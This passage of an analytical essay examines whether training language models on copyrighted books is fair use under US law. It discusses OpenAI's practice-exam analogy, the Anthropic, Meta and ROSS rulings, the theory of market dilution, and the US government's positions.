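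In its motion, OpenAI argues both that training is like human learning and that it is different. It compares a model in training to a student who takes a practice exam, checks the answer key and does better next time. Some twenty pages later, it argues that "pretraining an LLM is fundamentally different from reading a book".

The two statements are consistent if the comparison is about what the student and the model take away. On this account, a student takes ideas and techniques from a novel, and a model takes statistical patterns. Copyright protects none of these, so it doesn't matter that the student was reading and the model was not. To support the claim, OpenAI cites its practice of judging a model in training mainly by how well the model predicts text kept out of the training data. Memorising the training text would not help much on that test, so a good score is evidence that the model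 has learned something general.

Critics deny that a model takes only patterns from the works it is trained on. In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, Charlesworth (2025) argues that these works "do not vanish" but are encoded in the model token by token, and that the model relies on them to generate its output. The U.S. Copyright Office says that models absorb how authors select and arrange words, which it calls the essence of linguistic expression. It therefore rejects the claim that training is inherently non-expressive.

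The critics are right about the training signal. At each step, the software corrects the model towards the author's exact next word, and copyright protects the author's choice and order of words. But if Charlesworth means that every work survives in the parameters in recoverable form after training, the extraction studies suggest otherwise, since researchers could recover almost nothing of most books. A typical novel seems to leave only a very small adjustment to patterns that it shares with many others. No author owns a pattern such as delaying a revelation until the end of a chapter.

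The argument that a model learns patterns rather than copying text therefore has to be tested book by book. It is convincing for *Sandman Slim* but fails for *Harry Potter*, because Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of it.

Even where the comparison to human learning succeeds, it doesn't establish that the developer's purpose was transformative. The U.S. Copyright Office judges that purpose by what the finished model will be used for. It considers training on books highly transformative if the model will only moderate online content. It considers the training "at best, modestly transformative" if the model will produce works that appeal to the same audience as the originals, even though the model might learn in the same way in both cases.

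## How have US courts and the US government answered the argument?

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco issued the first rulings on training language models with copyrighted books, two days apart. Both found the training to be fair use, but they disagreed about whether it resembles teaching people to write.

### A reader who wants to be a writer

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It kept both sets of files in a permanent library and trained its models on selections from that library.

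Judge William Alsup treated the training and the library as separate uses. He found the training fair, comparing the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", who studies existing works to produce something different. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them again whenever they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing. He made a similar comparison on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. The authors feared a flood of competing books, and he answered that their complaint was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

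The authors did not allege that Claude had given its users infringing copies of their books. Alsup could therefore assume that the models had memorised the books and still find the training fair. He left open how he would rule if such copies had reached the public.

He also excused the scanning of the purchased books, because Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. He did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those books whether or not it trained on them, and planning to make fair use of some of them later did not entitle it to take them all for free. The comparison with a human reader did not help Anthropic here, because a plan to learn from books would not entitle an aspiring writer to steal them either.

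In a trial over the pirated copies, a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work if it found that Anthropic had infringed wilfully. In September 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The payment was for acquiring and keeping pirated copies and did not include a licence for future training. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's comparison.

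### Judge Chhabria and market dilution

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over the training of Meta's Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative, but partly because a model does not read as a person does. A model predicts a missing word and adjusts itself, billions of times over. The purpose is to build a tool that can edit an email or translate a passage, whereas people read books for other reasons.

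Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren as an "inapt analogy". A language model lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity they used to take, whereas a child who learns to write from books may grow up to write a few of her own. Chhabria thought Alsup had dismissed the danger of this competition.

Chhabria developed the theory of market dilution from it. Courts assessing market harm normally ask whether the defendant's product could replace the particular work the defendant copied. Chhabria argued that large numbers of new AI-written books could hurt the market for the originals even if none of the new books copied protected expression, because readers have limited time and money. He expected the damage to vary. AI-written mysteries probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie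 from being noticed. He thought developers would therefore often have to pay for their training material.

Meta won anyway. The authors had mainly argued that Llama could reproduce their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. The evidence showed that Llama would not produce more than about 50 words from any of the books, even when prompted in ways designed to extract them. Chhabria considered the licence-fee argument circular, as OpenAI does. The authors had barely mentioned dilution and had no useful evidence of it. The ruling bound only those thirteen authors, and Chhabria stressed that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general.

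His remarks about dilution are therefore dicta, meaning comments that did not decide the case and that other judges need not follow. They have some support in the statute, which tells courts to consider the effect of a use on the "potential market for or value of" a work and does not limit this to sales lost to copies. But copyright has never given authors a right to be free of competitors. Chhabria's answer depends on the speed and volume of machine writing, so he needed to explain why copyright should count a harm that it ignores when human writers cause it more slowly. His practical reason was that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to write, which dilution on this scale could destroy.

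### Learning from Westlaw's headnotes

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer of a legal search tool. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes court opinions with headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that would answer questions asked in plain language with passages from court opinions.

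*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS trained its software. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

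On 29 September 2026, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and two colleagues on the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough to qualify for protection, and that ROSS had used them "for a highly similar purpose", hoping to compete directly with Westlaw.

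ROSS argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers, whereas Westlaw showed them to lawyers. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court accepted this was arguably a slight difference, but then looked at what the training was for. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best".

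The court held that ROSS's case differed from the two lines of cases developers usually rely on. Google had scanned books to build a search tool that served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while ROSS wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. The copying in *Sega* and similar software cases had been necessary, but ROSS could have written its questions from ten million court opinions that nobody owns. It used the headnotes because that was quicker, and Brinsa reports that the judges answered that "ease is not a justification for copying".

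The ruling counts against the simple form of the freedom-to-learn argument. Montgomery-Reeves describes the software as learning, but that did not change the result. A law student could read the same headnotes, work out what makes a good answer and later start a rival to Westlaw without infringing anything. ROSS did something similar, but it made copies to do so, and the court considered what those copies were for.

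The decision's reach is less clear. Montgomery-Reeves notes that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court "went out of its way" to make this point, but that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026) takes the rights holders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and objects to the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that nobody can own a form of words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

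Madigan's warning has some basis. ROSS gave its customers passages from public court opinions, and those passages contained nothing that Thomson Reuters owned, but the court still counted the competition as market harm. A generative AI company can reply that ROSS set out to replace a specific product, whereas nobody builds a general-purpose chatbot to replace a particular novel. That reply is convincing for a chatbot that explains tax law, but weaker for one that a company advertises as a writer of thrillers.

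### The White House takes a side

President Trump adopted the comparison with human readers on 23 July 2025, at the launch of his AI Action Plan. He said that a person who reads a book or an article has "gained great knowledge" without violating copyright or having to make a deal with its publisher. He argued that AI should be able to use the same pool of knowledge because a developer could not possibly pay for every article and book. He added that copying or plagiarising an article was still forbidden.

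The Action Plan did not mention training on copyrighted works, so OpenAI's request that the government defend the company's view of fair use led to no policy. Trump's speech was sympathetic, but it did not change the law or address the copying that training requires.

In March 2026 the administration published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The framework took the view that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but it was more accommodating to rights holders than Trump's speech had been. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the administration recommended that Congress consider helping rights holders to negotiate licences collectively, and that it protect people against unauthorised digital replicas of themselves. It also recommended that Congress not legislate on when developers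 need a licence, leaving that question to the courts.

The Justice Department filed its statement on 1 September 2026 in the New York litigation against OpenAI. A federal statute lets the government give a court its views in a case it is not a party to. OpenAI had urged the government in March 2025 to weigh in on lawsuits that threatened "pro-innovation principles". Sag called the filing "a huge victory for OpenAI", though he noted that the judge may ignore it.

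The U.S. Department of Justice argues that training a model on a work and the model's output are separate uses, and that each needs its own fair use analysis. In its view, training cannot replace any book or article because it shows nothing to the public. If a model later reproduces an article, the publisher can sue over that output. The department takes no position on how developers acquire their copies, so its argument is of little use to OpenAI in defending its downloads of books from Library Genesis.

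They also attack the theory of market dilution. They point out that Chhabria developed it without briefing from the parties, and that he seemed to acknowledge that no court had ever decided a case on it. They argue that he overlooked copyright's requirement that a competing work be substantially similar to the original before it can do the kind of harm the law recognises, and that nobody can own a genre. They dismiss the U.S. Copyright Office's support for the theory as "threadbare", and mention that the head of the Office is in a legal fight over her removal.

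It is hard to separate training from output, and the government does not do so consistently. Its lawyers exclude the harm that a model's output may do to authors, but they count the benefits of that output, such as helping people write songs and film scripts, in favour of training. If the benefits of output are relevant to whether training was fair, the harms should be too. Sag, who agrees with most of the statement, also finds it "a little bit too categorical" on this point. He would analyse training and output separately but let a developer's handling of output influence the judgment about training.

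The Third Circuit's approach fits the government's statement even less well. ROSS brought the statement to the court's attention, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied its relevance. The judges decided the case four weeks after the government filed the statement, and they focused on the product rather than the training.

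### Joan Didion at the typewriter

The government's lawyers ridicule market dilution with the example of the novelist and essayist Joan Didion. As a teenager, Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories "to learn how the sentences worked", as she told *The Paris Review* in 1978. The lawyers argue that if Chhabria were right, Didion would have become liable to Hemingway every time she published something, because she had trained on his stories and her work competed with his.

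Didion's example is better than the usual comparison with a reader because she typed out stories word for word, copying them as a developer's software does, to learn technique. Hardly anyone would want to punish her for that. So it is acceptable for at least some people to copy a whole work to learn from it and then compete with its author.

But her copying looks fair for reasons that have little to do with learning. She was a teenager typing at home, with no product to sell, and nobody would have bought her typescript in place of the book. Without those facts, the result can change. In *Texaco*, the company lost even though its scientists also copied in order to learn.

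The story also misdescribes Chhabria's theory. He located any infringement in the copying done for training, and treated the works a model later writes as evidence of how much harm that copying causes. He did not suggest that each of those works also infringes the works the model was trained on. At most, Didion would have owed Hemingway something for the pages she typed, and nothing more for publishing a novel. Even the typed pages would have been safe under Chhabria's approach, because one more talented writer does not flood the market for fiction.

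The government could make a better argument under the fourth factor, where courts consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. If every ambitious teenager in America typed out Hemingway and learned to write well, far more good fiction would compete for readers and Hemingway's estate might earn less, but it would be strange to call this a harm that copyright should prevent. This version of the example supports Alsup's point about schoolchildren. Chhabria could still answer that each teenager would need years to write a book, while a model needs minutes. The disagreement is then about whether volume alone can turn lawful competition into a legal injury, and an anecdote about a single writer can't settle that.

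### Practice exams before Judge Stein

The government addressed the statement to Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan, who is handling the suits that the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others have brought against OpenAI. The authors' case concerns seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. Three days after the filing, OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial.

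The comparison with a student's practice exam comes from this motion. OpenAI calls training a model and taking practice exams "roughly analogous". In its analogy, the training text is the exam paper, the actual next word is the answer key, and adjusting the parameters is like thinking about one's mistakes. Text the model has never seen is the real exam. The analogy is fair about the purpose of training, since schools and developers gain little from a student or model that can only recite the practice papers.

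The practice exam comparison is less helpful to OpenAI in two other respects. First, the answer key in a practice exam usually contains facts or methods, which nobody owns, while the answer key in training is the author's own wording, which copyright protects. Second, a student who took the same exam a thousand times would memorize the answers, as a model does with a book that appears many times in its training data.

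The analogy also leaves out where the practice papers came from. OpenAI has argued that downloading and training were a single use, and judges have disagreed about similar arguments from other companies. Chhabria accepted Meta's and judged the downloads by their purpose, which was training, while Alsup rejected Anthropic's.

The authors suing OpenAI reject the whole comparison. They also offer Stein the evidence of market dilution that Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey*. OpenAI quotes Chhabria's view that training is "highly" transformative, but argues that his theory of dilution has no basis in copyright law.

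Outside groups have submitted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs. Stein must follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, which decided both the Google Books case and *Texaco*. Alsup, Chhabria and the Third Circuit have no authority over his court, so he need not follow their rulings.
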